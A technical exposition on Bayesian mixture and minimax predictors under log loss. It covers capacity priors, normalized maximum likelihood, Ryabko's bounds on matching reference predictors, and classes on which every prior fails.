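Capacity, in bits, is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of members we can distinguish from the data. *Logistic Regression Regret* (2020) uses a result of Davisson's to show that if we can reliably distinguish $M$ members of a class, every predictor must lose about $\log_2 M$ bits on at least one of them. After $n$ tosses of a coin, we can distinguish about $\sqrt n$ biases, so the minimax loss over all coins is about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits, the same rate that we found for simple priors.

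For a short horizon, the best prior on all coins gives weight to only a few of them. For two tosses, it gives weight 15/34 to the coin that always lands heads, 15/34 to the one that always lands tails, and 2/17 to the fair coin. Its worst loss is $\log_2(17/8)$, or 1.09 bits. For any number of tosses $n$, there is a best prior that gives weight to at most $n+1$ coins, because $n$ tosses can produce only $n+1$ different numbers of heads.

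As $n$ grows, the best prior comes to resemble the Jeffreys prior. Over 1,000 tosses, the capacity is about 4.6 bits. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which uses the Jeffreys prior, loses 4.6 bits on a fair coin and 5.8 on a coin that always lands the same way up. A better prior could therefore reduce the loss by little more than a bit.

These best priors are safe only up to the horizon they were made for. After one head and one tail, the two-toss prior has all its weight on the fair coin, and if the coin lands heads 3/4 of the time, the predictor loses 0.189 bits on every later toss. In the class of three coins with biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the best prior for any horizon up to ten tosses gives the fair coin no weight at all, because a mixture of the other two coins predicts its tosses well enough over so short a run. With this prior, the predictor would lose about 188 bits over 1,000 tosses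 of a fair coin.

The minimax loss concerns only the worst member of the class. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) recounts a stronger version of the theorem, proved by Merhav and Feder, that also covers the other members. For any predictor, the members on which it loses much less than the capacity have little total weight under the best prior. This matters for classes with a large capacity, because when the capacity is only a few bits, there is little loss to reduce.

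A predictor that is trained on past data and judged only on its later forecasts needs a different prior. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) extends the regret-capacity theorem to this case. The best predictor is still a mixture, but its prior maximizes the information that the later observations add about the environment beyond the training data. According to Fogel and Feder, nobody has a closed formula for this prior, even for independent draws from a finite set of symbols. For such draws, adding 3/4 to each symbol's count instead of the Jeffreys prior's 1/2, with adjustments near the extremes, gives the best possible leading term in the regret.

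### Normalized maximum likelihood

The capacity prior minimizes the expected loss against the true environment. We may instead want low regret on every single sequence against the member that fits it best in hindsight. The best predictor for this purpose is the normalized maximum likelihood predictor, or NML:

$$\text{NML}_n(x_1 \dots x_n) = \frac{\max_{\nu \in C} \nu(x_1 \dots x_n)}{c_n}, \qquad c_n = \sum_{y_1 \dots y_n} \max_{\nu \in C} \nu(y_1 \dots y_n)$$

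The normalized maximum likelihood predictor gives each sequence of length $n$ the highest probability that any member of the class gives it, divided by the sum $c_n$ of these highest probabilities over all such sequences. Its regret is therefore $\log_2 c_n$ on every sequence. Any other predictor must give some sequence a lower probability, and its regret on that sequence exceeds $\log_2 c_n$. Koolen attributes this theorem to Shtarkov.

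For two tosses and the class of all coins, the highest probability any coin assigns is 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 for each mixed sequence. These sum to 5/2, so NML assigns the sequences probabilities of 2/5, 2/5, 1/10 and 1/10.

| Predictor for two tosses | Probability of two heads | Worst expected loss | Worst regret in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with the capacity prior | 8/17 | 1.09 bits | 3.09 bits |
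| NML | 2/5 | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 3/8 | 1.42 bits | 1.42 bits |
| Laplace | 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

The capacity prior does better on expected loss but badly on the sequence of one head and one tail, because it gives little weight to any coin that can produce that sequence. Over 1,000 tosses, NML has a regret of about 5.3 bits on every sequence, compared with a capacity of 4.6 bits. The minimax expected loss cannot exceed $\log_2 c_n$, because the true coin does no better than the best coin in hindsight. We can therefore use $\log_2 c_n$ as an upper limit for the capacity when the capacity is hard to compute.

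NML need not be a Bayesian mixture. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (Barron, Roos and Watanabe, 2014) gives an example with one observation, three possible outcomes and a class made up of the distributions (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The highest probability that any member gives each outcome is 1/2, so NML gives each outcome 1/3. The only weights that produce this forecast are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. A prior cannot have negative weights, so no Bayesian mixture on this class equals NML. For coins, however, Barron and colleagues numerically found priors that match NML to within a tenth of a percent on every sequence.

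A more awkward problem is that NML has a separate version for each $n$, and these versions are inconsistent with each other. Ryabko shows this with four environments. Three of them always start with 00, 01 and 11 respectively, and the fourth starts with 00 or 01 with equal probability. For $n=1$, NML gives a first symbol of 0 a probability of 1/2. For $n=2$, it gives 00, 01 and 11 a probability of 1/3 each, so the first symbol is 0 with probability 2/3. Dividing the two-step probabilities by the one-step probability to forecast the symbol after a 0 gives 2/3 for 0 and 2/3 for 1. These sum to 4/3, so they aren't a valid forecast, and log loss calculated this way can even be negative. The discrepancy is usually much smaller. For coins, the two-toss version gives two heads a probability of 0.400, and the three-toss version gives 0.397.

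### One prior for every horizon

Someone who doesn't know when the forecasting will stop can combine the priors for different horizons. For each $n$, take the best prior for $n$ steps and give it a share of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares sum to 1, so the weighted average of the priors is itself a prior on the class. By the basic bound, its mixture loses at most $\log_2$ of the inverse share more than the mixture made for horizon $n$. For every member and every $n$, therefore,

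$$L_n(\mu,\xi) \le C_n + 2\log_2 n + 0.72$$

If no prior reaches the capacity exactly, we can use one that comes within one bit of it. Ryabko combines the NML predictors in the same way, after extending each one beyond its horizon with infinitely many zeros.

The joining adds 20.6 bits at 1,000 steps and 40.6 bits at a million. For coins, this is far more than the capacity, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule does better without joining. The method is useful for classes where nobody has found such a rule.

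We can often reduce the extra loss by joining only the priors for horizons 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A predictor's total log loss never falls as the sequence gets longer, so the prior for 1,024 steps also limits the total loss at step 1,000. If the $j$-th of these horizons gets a share of $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$, joining the priors adds 7.4 bits to the bound at 1,000 steps and 9.4 at a million. The bound also uses the higher capacity at the next power of two. For coins this adds about half a bit at most, but if the capacity grows in proportion to $n$, it can almost double the bound.

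If the capacity $C_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the bound guarantees that the loss per step goes to zero on every member of the class, as Ryabko (2009) proved in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*. If it grows in proportion to $n$, learning may be impossible. For example, no predictor learns the class of all binary sequences, whose capacity is $n$ bits.

But a class can be learnable even when its capacity grows in proportion to $n$. One example is the class of stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time. A mixture over Markov models of every memory length achieves a vanishing loss per step on each stationary process, though no single rate holds for all of them.

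An even simpler case is the class of all binary sequences that are all zeros from some point on. The first $n$ symbols can be anything, so the capacity is $n$ at every horizon. Always forecasting 1/2 is then minimax optimal for every $n$, and combining copies of that predictor leaves it unchanged. This predictor loses one bit at every step. Yet the class is countable, so any prior that gives every member positive weight has finite total loss on each sequence. For such a class, minimax loss at each horizon is a poor criterion for choosing a prior.

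### A prior that nearly matches any reference predictor

We can ask for something more useful than a good worst case. Take a particular reference predictor $\rho$, and look for a prior that does nearly as well as $\rho$ on each member separately. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, proved that there always is one. For any class $C$ of environments over a finite set of symbols and any predictor $\rho$, some prior on countably many members of $C$ gives a mixture $\xi$ with

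$$L_n(\mu,\xi) \le L_n(\mu,\rho) + 8\log_2 n + O(\log\log n)$$

for every $\mu$ in $C$ and every $n$. The theorem has no conditions on the class, and $\rho$ may lie outside it and look nothing like its members.

*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) gives an example of this kind. The class consists of all binary sequences in which the long-run fraction of ones is 1/3. Treated as a predictor, each sequence assigns probability one to itself and zero to every other sequence. The reference is a coin that gives a one with probability 1/3, which loses 0.918 bits per step in the long run on every sequence in the class. It isn't obvious that any weighting of the deterministic sequences could do as well.

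There are about $2^{913}$ ways to arrange 333 ones among the first 1,000 symbols. If we pick one member of the class for each arrangement and weight them equally, the mixture loses about 913 bits on any member that starts with one of these arrangements, while the coin loses 918. To cover every possible number of ones and every horizon, we have to divide the weight further, which adds about 31 bits to the loss at 1,000 steps. The mixture leaves out most members of the class, but for each member and each horizon it includes one that matches it up to that horizon.

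### How the proof works

The proof extends this counting method to any class. For a fixed horizon $n$ and binary symbols, Ryabko first averages $\rho$ with a predictor that always gives each symbol probability 1/2. This adds at most one bit to the loss and ensures that the averaged predictor gives every sequence of length $n$ a probability of at least $2^{-n-1}$.

Next, for each member $\mu$, he sorts the sequences of length $n$ by their likelihood ratio $\mu(x)/\rho(x)$. He sets aside the sequences whose ratio is below $1/n$, since their total probability under $\mu$ is at most $1/n$. On the remaining sequences, the logarithm of the ratio lies between $-\log_2 n$ and $n+1$. He divides this range into about $n/\log\log n$ bands, so that within each band the ratio is known to within about $\log\log n$ bits, apart from some padding at the ends. The sequences in each band form the cell of $\mu$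 in that band.

Then he lists members for each band, starting with the one whose cell has the highest probability under $\rho$. At each later step, he adds the member whose cell contributes the most probability not yet covered. The contributions do not overlap and never increase, so the $l$-th is at most $1/l$. After $l$ choices, the uncovered part of any member's cell has probability at most $1/l$ under $\rho$.

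The required list length depends on the band. In the band where members give sequences about $2^{20}$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives them, if the uncovered part of a cell has probability $1/l$ under $\rho$, it can have probability about $2^{20}/l$ under a member. For that to be negligible, the list needs about $2^{20}n^2$ entries.

Ryabko gives the $l$-th member on the list a weight proportional to $1/(l\log^2 l)$, which decreases slowly. For a member near the end of this list, the small weight adds 20 bits to the predictor's loss, plus a few multiples of $\log_2 n$. But the member gives the sequences in its cell about $2^{20}$ times the probability that $\rho$ does, which reduces the loss by 20 bits. The same cancellation occurs in every band, because long lists are necessary only where the members predict much better than $\rho$. If the weights halved at each place on the list,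 the added loss would be far too large to cancel.

The sequences that the lists do not cover have total probability at most about $2/n$ under the true environment, but the loss would be infinite if the mixture gave one of them probability zero. Ryabko therefore reserves half of the total weight for a regularizer. For every horizon and every sequence that some member of the class can produce, the regularizer includes a member that gives the sequence at least half the highest probability that any member gives it. The loss on an uncovered sequence is then at most about $n$ bits, apart from logarithmic terms. Because these sequences have total probability at most about $2/n$, they add only about two bits to the expected loss.

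Finally, he averages the lists over all bands and horizons. There are nearly $n$ bands, so each division of the weight among them adds about $\log_2 n$ bits of loss. The eight logarithms come from the following sources.

| Source of the cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Dividing the weight among horizons | $\log_2 n$ |
| Dividing it among possible numbers of bands | $\log_2 n$ |
| Dividing it among the bands | $\log_2 n$ |
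| Place on the list, beyond the part that cancels | $2\log_2 n$ |
| The factor $\log^2 l$ in the list weights | $2\log_2 n$ |
| The lowest ratio kept, $1/n$ | $\log_2 n$ |

At least one of these terms looks unnecessary, because the proof uses only one number of bands at each horizon. We could fix that number beforehand and save $\log_2 n$ bits. Ryabko suggests that using fewer horizons might save part of another term, but this is harder here than for the capacity priors, because the gap between the mixture's loss and that of $\rho$ can shrink and grow again between two horizons. He leaves open whether a term of order $\log n$ is necessary, although he proves that for some classes the excess cannot stay below a constant.

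### What 8 log n amounts to

The lower-order terms are not negligible at ordinary lengths. For binary symbols, the constants in Ryabko's proof give the following totals.

| Steps | $8\log_2 n$ | Whole bound | Whole bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79.7 bits | about 103 bits | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 159.5 bits | about 187 bits | 0.0002 |

If the reference loses 0.918 bits per step, as in the coin example above, the mixture's loss is at most about 11% higher after 1,000 steps and 0.02% higher after a million. So the theorem is strong for difficult classes, where every predictor keeps losing. It is useless for predicting 1,000 coin tosses, where the best possible loss is below five bits and the excess the theorem allows is twenty times as large. It is also unnecessary for a finite class, unless the class is so large that equal weights would allow a larger excess.

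The larger limitation is that the prior depends on the reference $\rho$. Constructing the prior requires knowing $\rho$ and comparing it with every member of the class on every sequence, and there are already about $10^{30}$ binary sequences of length 100. Anyone who has a good $\rho$ could instead predict with it directly. Ryabko gives no general method for finding the prior from the class alone, and calls this the most important problem for further research. For someone designing a predictor, the theorem is mainly a reason to search among priors on the class before other kinds of predictor, provided that the class contains the truth.

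We can match several references at once by averaging their priors, which adds one bit of loss each time the number of references doubles. But no single prior can match all references. Each member of the class is a possible reference, and it has zero loss when it is also the true environment. A prior that matched them all would therefore lose only about $8\log_2 n$ bits on every member, which is impossible for a class such as the set of all binary sequences.

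### What follows for long sequences

Over an infinite sequence, an excess of order $\log n$ disappears from the average loss per step. Define the asymptotic minimax loss of a class as

$$V_C = \inf_{\rho} \sup_{\mu \in C} \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} L_n(\mu,\rho)$$

The limsup is the highest level to which the loss per step keeps returning. Some mixture of countably many members always attains $V_C$. To construct it, we take a sequence of references whose worst losses per step approach $V_C$, find a prior for each by Ryabko's theorem, and average these priors. For each reference, averaging adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss, so it doesn't change the loss per step in the limit.

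Ryabko's 2009 paper proved this only for classes with $V_C = 0$. For other classes, its method would guarantee only that the loss is at most $2V_C$, because it relies on each chosen member being about as good as the reference. The later proof also uses the fact that members in the higher bands are much better than the reference on their own cells.

Classes with a positive $V_C$ are easy to find. Suppose a coin's bias can change without warning, on average once every 100 tosses. Even if the coin only switches between always landing heads and always landing tails, there are about $2^{0.08n}$ ways to place the changes in $n$ tosses, so no predictor can guarantee an average loss below 0.08 bits per toss. The theorem still guarantees that some prior achieves the lowest possible worst-case loss. Other examples mix predictable and unpredictable parts, such as a process that follows a simple model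 after rain and may do anything at other times.

In decision theory, a set of predictors is essentially complete if, for every predictor outside it, the set contains one that is at least as good on every member of the class. A Bayes rule is a predictor that minimizes the average loss under some prior. If we judge predictors by their limiting loss per step, the Bayes rules with countable priors are essentially complete. This is stronger than matching a predictor's worst-case loss, because some Bayes rule does at least as well as that predictor on every member of the class.

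It does not single out a best predictor. Ryabko shows that if $V_C$ is positive, we can improve on every predictor. We choose a member of the class on which the predictor's limiting loss is positive, and average the predictor with that member using equal weights. The limiting loss drops to zero on that member and does not rise on any other, because averaging adds at most one bit to the total loss. We can repeat this forever. We therefore cannot use limiting loss to choose between priors that already attain $V_C$, and have to compare their losses over finite horizons instead.

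The order of play may affect this limit. In the minimax problem, we choose a predictor, then an opponent chooses the worst environment for it. In the maximin problem, the opponent first announces a probability distribution over the class, then we choose the best predictor for it. At a fixed horizon, the redundancy–capacity theorem makes the two values equal, so knowing the distribution doesn't help us against the worst one. Ryabko asked in 2016 whether the values are also equal for the limiting loss per step, and his 2020 book still lists the question as open. It seems that no one has published an answer since.

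The minimax and maximin values can differ when the class is arbitrary, which Ryabko allows. The axiom of choice lets us construct a Bernstein set, a set of infinite binary sequences that intersects every uncountable closed set but contains none of them. Let the class be the sequences in such a set, each treated as a deterministic environment. Every measurable subset of this class is countable, so the opponent can announce only a distribution over countably many sequences. A mixture with the same weights has a limiting loss of zero on each of these sequences, so the maximin value is zero.

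If we must choose our predictor first, the result is the opposite. For any predictor, the sequences on which its limiting loss is at least one bit per step have probability 1 under fair coin tosses. This set of sequences therefore contains an uncountable closed subset, and the class includes at least one sequence from that subset. The minimax value is one bit per step, which is as bad as guessing. The classes people use in practice are measurable, and this construction does not settle the question for them.

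## A reference predictor that no prior can fully match

Ryabko's theorem allows the mixture to fall about $8\log_2 n$ bits behind the reference. For some classes, this gap must grow without limit, whichever prior we choose. Ryabko proved this in 2018 with the binary sequences that are all zeros from some point on. The reference is a fair coin, which loses one bit at every step and is very poorly suited to these sequences. Yet no prior on the class keeps its mixture at most a fixed number of bits behind the coin on every member at every step.

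### Why every prior falls behind the coin

The class is countable, so a prior is a list of weights. Let $W(n)$ be the total weight of the members that have no 1 after step $n$. Every member eventually counts towards $W(n)$, so $W(n)$ rises to 1. The members that still have a 1 to come have total weight $1-W(n)$, which shrinks to zero.

Now take all the sequences of length $n+1$ that end in a 1. There are $2^n$ of them, one for each way to fill the first $n$ places. A member with no 1 after step $n$ cannot begin with any of these sequences, so the mixture's probabilities for them add up to at most $1-W(n)$. At least one of them therefore has a probability of at most $2^{-n}(1-W(n))$. If we continue that sequence with zeros forever, we get a member $\mu$ of the class, and on this member

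$$L_{n+1}(\mu,\xi) \ge n + \log_2 \frac{1}{1-W(n)}$$

The coin's total loss by then is $n+1$ bits, so the mixture's loss is larger by at least $\log_2\frac{1}{1-W(n)} - 1$ bits. This excess grows without limit as the leftover weight $1-W(n)$ goes to zero.

The one-bit correction almost disappears if we wait a little longer. There are $2^n(2^k-1)$ sequences of length $n+k$ with a 1 somewhere in the last $k$ places, and the same argument reduces the correction to $\log_2\frac{1}{1-2^{-k}}$ bits, which is about 0.0014 bits for $k=10$. Ryabko does not track the correction in his proof, and his theorem does not depend on it.

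We can reach the same conclusion by considering infinite sequences. Suppose the mixture were never more than $b$ bits behind the coin. It would then give every finite sequence at least $2^{-b}$ times the coin's probability, and the same would hold for every event, including the event that infinitely many 1s appear. The coin gives that event probability 1, so the mixture would have to give it at least $2^{-b}$. But no member of the class has infinitely many 1s, so the mixture gives it probability 0.

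### How slowly the excess can grow

The prior determines how fast the leftover weight falls, and so how large an excess we can prove. The table gives this excess, $\log_2\frac{1}{1-W(n)}$, for four priors, before the correction of at most one bit.

| Leftover weight after step $n$ | $n = 2^{10}$ | $n = 2^{20}$ | $n = 2^{40}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-n}$ | 1,024 bits | 1,048,576 bits | about $10^{12}$ bits |
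| $1/n$ | 10 bits | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| $1/\log_2 n$ | 3.3 bits | 4.3 bits | 5.3 bits |
| $1/\log_2\log_2 n$ | 1.7 bits | 2.1 bits | 2.4 bits |

A prior can hold the excess down to these values. For each $t$, we divide the weight reserved for "the last 1 comes at step $t$" equally among the $2^{t-1}$ members that fit this description. Every beginning of length $n$ then has the same total weight among the members with a 1 after step $n$. The mixture therefore gives each beginning a probability of at least $2^{-n}(1-W(n))$, so its excess over the coin is at most $\log_2\frac{1}{1-W(n)}$ bits. Sampling from this mixture amounts to tossing a fair coin until a randomly chosen step, writing a 1 at that step, and writing zeros afterwards. The reference is the limiting case in which the tossing never stops, whereas a prior on this class can only delay the stop.

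A prior can postpone the forced excess for as long as we like. If we replace the leftover weight at every step by its square root, the weight still goes to zero, but the forced excess is half as large. We can repeat this forever, so there is no best prior for matching the coin. Slower decay also adds little loss on the members. If we average an existing prior equally with one whose leftover weight falls more slowly, the mixture loses at most one bit more on any member than the existing prior does.

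As an extreme case, suppose the universal prior gives the members whose last 1 comes at step $t$ a total weight proportional to $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $t$. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) notes that the tails of this series are at least as large, up to a constant factor, as those of any computable convergent series. The forced excess therefore grows at least as slowly as under any computable choice of weights, give or take a constant. Because these weights are not computable, the result shows a limit on what priors can do but doesn't provide a prior that can be implemented.

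### The costly member keeps changing

The upper bound requires one prior that works for every member and every $n$. For the lower bound, which shows that a constant excess is not always enough, it suffices to find one member and one time at which the prior fails. Ryabko proves slightly more, namely that every prior fails at infinitely many times, by amounts that grow without limit. But the member on which it fails may be different each time. The growth rate also depends on the prior, so the theorem gives no specific rate.

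If the prior gives every member some weight, the mixture eventually has a lower total loss than the coin on each member, because the mixture's total loss is finite while the coin's keeps growing.

An example shows how quickly the comparison reverses. Suppose the members whose last 1 comes at step $t$ equally share a total weight of $\frac{1}{(t+1)(t+2)}$, with $t=0$ for the all-zero sequence. The leftover weight is then $\frac{1}{n+2}$. On any member whose last 1 comes at step 1,000, the total losses are as follows.

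| Step | Fair coin | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 1,010.0 bits |
| 1,010 | 1,010 bits | 1,018.4 bits |
| 1,019 | 1,019 bits | 1,018.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,018.9 bits |

The coin's ten-bit lead is gone 19 steps after the last 1. If the last 1 comes at step 1,000,000, the lead is about 20 bits and lasts 39 steps. To keep the coin ahead, an opponent would have to keep adding 1s forever, but a sequence with infinitely many 1s is not in the class.

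For priors spread over a continuous range of parameters, where no single value has positive weight, *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) recounts a similar fact. Given any competing predictor, for almost every parameter value, the competitor's lead over the mixture stays bounded with probability 1 on data generated by that value. The exceptional values have prior weight zero, and the bound may differ from one sequence to the next.

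### Why the best worst case at each horizon is a poor target

The coin is minimax optimal for this class at every horizon. A mixture whose leftover weight is $1/\log_2 n$ has a slightly larger worst-case loss, exceeding the coin's 1,048,576 bits by about 4.3 bits, or 0.0004%, at step $2^{20}$. Someone who chose a predictor by its worst case at each horizon would prefer the coin because of those four bits, even though the coin's loss grows forever on every member of the class and the mixture's loss eventually stops growing on each one.

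The mistake comes from choosing a new worst case at each horizon. The worst members at step 1,000 are those with a 1 near step 1,000, and they may be easy to predict by step 2,000. If we plot the mixture's loss against time for each member, each curve flattens out, but the maximum over all the curves rises by about one bit per step because different members reach it at different times.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, make the same objection to a standard theory of classification, in which a learner uses labelled examples to label new ones. In that theory, the goal is the lowest worst-case error at each number of examples $n$, so the worst source of data may change as $n$ grows. In practice, the source stays the same while the learner collects more examples. Bousquet and colleagues instead require one learning algorithm whose error falls at a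 given rate on every source, but allow the constants in that rate to depend on the source. They assume that the class of classifiers under study contains some with arbitrarily small error. Apart from trivial classes, the best rate is then either exponential, proportional to $1/n$, or arbitrarily slow. Some classes that are not learnable under the standard theory are learnable at an exponential rate in this sense. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) drops the assumption about small error and finds four possible rates instead of three.

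These results concern error rates, not log loss, but they present the same choice. A guarantee for each source separately is closer to what a forecaster will experience, but the forecaster doesn't know its constants. After 1,000 zeros in a row, nobody can tell whether a source in Ryabko's class will produce another 1. A worst-case bound at a fixed horizon does tell the forecaster how bad the result can be by then, and minimizing it is sensible if the work really ends at that horizon.

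Even when the minimax target is sensible at each horizon, a single predictor may be unable to meet all the targets. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) cites the example of a forecaster who combines the advice of two experts, with bounded losses. If the horizon $T$ is known, the lowest regret the forecaster can guarantee is about $0.80\sqrt{T}$. If the guarantee must hold at all horizons, the lowest regret is about $1.31\sqrt{T}$, or 64% more. At the time, nobody knew whether such a difference remains for large numbers of experts.

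This conflict does not arise in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, where a single mixture satisfies the upper bound on minimax regret at every horizon. The proof starts from priors that also give weight to models outside the class, which the minimax problem permits. Ryabko's upper bound avoids the conflict differently. His prior for each horizon is built to imitate the given reference instead of minimizing the worst case.

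### Closing the gap between the bounds

In his 2020 book, Ryabko still lists the gap between this slow growth and $8\log_2 n$ as open. He says it matters for classes such as finite-memory processes, whose best possible loss is of order $\log n$, because the excess could be larger than the loss we are trying to match. No one seems to have published a tighter bound since, but one follows from two standard tools.

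The first tool deals with a single known horizon $n$. Let the reference $\rho$ produce the data, and choose the mixture $\xi$ of members that predicts these data best, leaving aside any sequences that no member can produce. Since $\xi$ is the best choice, we can't improve it by moving a little weight to any member $\mu$. Writing this condition out gives

$$\sum_{x_1 \dots x_n} \mu(x_1 \dots x_n)\,\frac{\rho(x_1 \dots x_n)}{\xi(x_1 \dots x_n)} \le 1$$

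*The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) studies this kind of projection much more generally, for hypothesis testing. Under $\mu$, the ratio $\rho/\xi$ has an average of at most 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average of $\log_2(\rho/\xi)$, which equals $L_n(\mu,\xi) - L_n(\mu,\rho)$, is at most 0. Therefore, at a single known horizon, for any reference, some prior on the class matches it on every member, with an excess that is zero or as small as we like. For Ryabko's class, this prior gives equal weight to the $2^n$ members that have no 1 after step $n$, and its mixture equals the coin for $n$ steps.

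If we combine the priors for all horizons using Ryabko's weights, which are proportional to $1/(n\log^2 n)$, the excess is at most $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ plus about one bit, which already removes seven of the eight logarithms.

The second tool provides one prior for all steps up to some $m$. Imagine an opponent who picks a member and a step $n \le m$ at random, with odds that we know. We use the opponent's odds on the members as our prior, so that, before we learn which member the opponent picked, the data follow our own mixture. When a mixture produces the data, Ville's inequality limits how far any rival can get ahead of it: the probability that the reference is ever more than $b$ bits ahead is at most $2^{-b}$. The reference's largest lead therefore averages at most

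$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-b}\,db = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits}$$

The opponent has to choose the step without seeing the data, so it cannot gain more than this on average. We can hold the opponent to 1.44 bits whatever the odds are. By the minimax theorem, there is a single mixture that stays within 1.44 bits of the reference, or arbitrarily little above that, on every member and at every step up to $m$.

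We now combine these priors for $m = 2, 4, 8$ and so on into a single prior, giving the $j$-th a weight of $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$. For binary symbols, the bounds on the excess compare as follows.

| Steps | Ryabko's bound | One prior for each horizon | Priors for $m = 2, 4, 8, \dots$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 103 bits | about 18 bits | 8.8 bits |
| 1,000,000 | about 187 bits | about 30 bits | 10.8 bits |

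If we space the horizons more widely, so that each is the square of the one before (4, 16, 256, 65,536, ...), the bound at a million steps falls to 6.8 bits. For any function that grows without limit, we can space the horizons widely enough to keep the excess below that function plus a constant. So no class or reference requires the $\log n$ term, and the only growth we cannot avoid is the very slow growth in Ryabko's example. For finite-memory processes, the excess can be small compared with the loss.

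This does not make the prior easier to find, because the minimax theorem only guarantees that a suitable mixture exists. Finding it for a long sequence would require solving a game with an enormous number of possible observations.

### Deciding whether the reference's lead matters

Anyone whose Bayesian mixture loses to a simple rule should ask on which data source it loses, and at what time. With the prior from the example above, the coin is ahead at step 1,000 only on members that have a 1 among their last 19 symbols, and never by more than ten bits. Suppose that a 1 marks a day when a newly installed machine breaks down, and that every machine eventually stops breaking down. The coin's lead matters only to someone who adds up the losses within three weeks of the last breakdown and cares about a difference of ten bits in a thousand. If the forecasts continue for another year, the mixture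 finishes hundreds of bits ahead.

We therefore look for the source and stopping time with the largest excess, then follow that source for longer. A lead that soon disappears is a reason to change the prior only if the work could plausibly stop while the lead lasts, which may well be the case when most runs are short.

If the case does matter, we can extend the prior outside the class by averaging the mixture equally with the reference itself, the coin. On any member, the resulting predictor loses at most one bit more than the coin. Its total loss on each member is still finite, at most one bit above the mixture's. On the members in the table, it has lost 1,001 bits at step 1,000, and its total loss never exceeds 1,020 bits. Ryabko's lower bound does not apply to this predictor, because half of its weight is on the coin, which is outside the class.

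If the reference predictor's lead keeps growing on a single source, the prior must give that source no weight, because the basic bound rules out such growth for any source with positive weight. The class might not contain the source at all.

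## When the true environment lies outside the class

The basic bound holds even on data that no member of the class could have produced. In a countable class, we can give every member a positive weight, so the regret against each one stays below a fixed number of bits. In an uncountable class, all but countably many members must have weight zero. This does little harm if one of the members is true, because for any reference predictor, some prior then does nearly as well, but it can do a lot of harm if the truth may lie outside the class. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs a class for which one predictor has vanishing average regret against every member on any data, yet every prior on the class leads to regret that grows linearly on some data.

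### A class on which every prior fails

The alphabet has three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. A coin gives a 1 with probability 1/3 and a 0 otherwise. An infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is called typical if its share of 1s approaches 1/3 about as fast as it would in the coin's tosses. Ryabko allows a deviation of $\log t/\sqrt t$ after $t$ symbols, and the coin produces a typical sequence with probability 1.

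Each typical sequence $x$ defines one member of the class. This member uses the coin's probabilities as long as the observations match $x$. Once they differ from $x$, it predicts a 2 with certainty forever.

If the data are one particular typical sequence $x$, the best member of the class is the one built on $x$. It forecasts like the coin throughout and loses 0.918 bits per symbol, but it isn't the true environment. Data sampled from it would usually turn into 2s within a few symbols, and would follow $x$ for 1,000 symbols with probability about $2^{-918}$.

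Ryabko's reference predictor is an equal average of three parts: the coin, a uniform guess among the three symbols, and a mixture of all sequences that are all 2s from some point on. On a typical sequence, its total loss exceeds the coin's by at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits. The mixture handles data on which a member has switched to 2s, and the uniform guess keeps the loss finite on everything else. The average regret against each member therefore goes to zero on any data.

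A Bayesian mixture on the class cannot do this. Let $\beta$ be the coin, and let $W(x_1 \dots x_{n-1})$ be the total prior weight of the members whose own sequences begin with $x_1 \dots x_{n-1}$. Only these members give the first $n$ symbols of $x$ a positive probability, and they all give them the coin's probability, so

$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) = \beta(x_1 \dots x_n)\, W(x_1 \dots x_{n-1})$$

The loss is the sum of two terms, $\log_2(1/\beta)$ and $\log_2(1/W)$. If we draw $x$ from the coin, the first term averages 0.918 bits per symbol. The second is at least as large, apart from one missing symbol, because the weights $W$ form a probability distribution over beginnings, and no distribution can encode the coin's tosses in fewer than 0.918 bits each on average. The mixture therefore loses at least 1.837 bits per symbol on average.

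| Predictor | Average loss over 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|
| Best member | 918 bits |
| Ryabko's reference | at most 920 bits |
| Uniform guess among three symbols | 1,585 bits |
| Mixture with the best prior on the class | 1,836 bits |

Even the best mixture does worse than guessing. Since the bound concerns an average over typical sequences, changing the prior can't limit the poor predictions to a few unlucky sequences.

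A mixture did match the coin on the class of deterministic sequences whose long-run share of 1s is 1/3. Each member of that class gave its own sequence probability 1, so the small prior weight was the only source of loss. In Ryabko's class, by contrast, each member gives its own sequence a probability of only $2^{-0.918n}$, and the prior weight multiplies this by another factor of about the same size.

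### Where the second half of the loss comes from

The mixture wastes probability on the symbol 2, which never occurs. Suppose the prior draws the members' sequences from the coin itself, which is the best choice here. If the last symbol was a 0, a third of the current weight is on members whose sequences had a 1 at that place. These members have just departed from the data, so they now predict a 2 with certainty. Bayes' rule has not yet lowered their weight, because they gave the 0 the same probability as the members whose sequences had a 0 there.

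| Last symbol | Forecast for 0 | Forecast for 1 | Forecast for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/3 |

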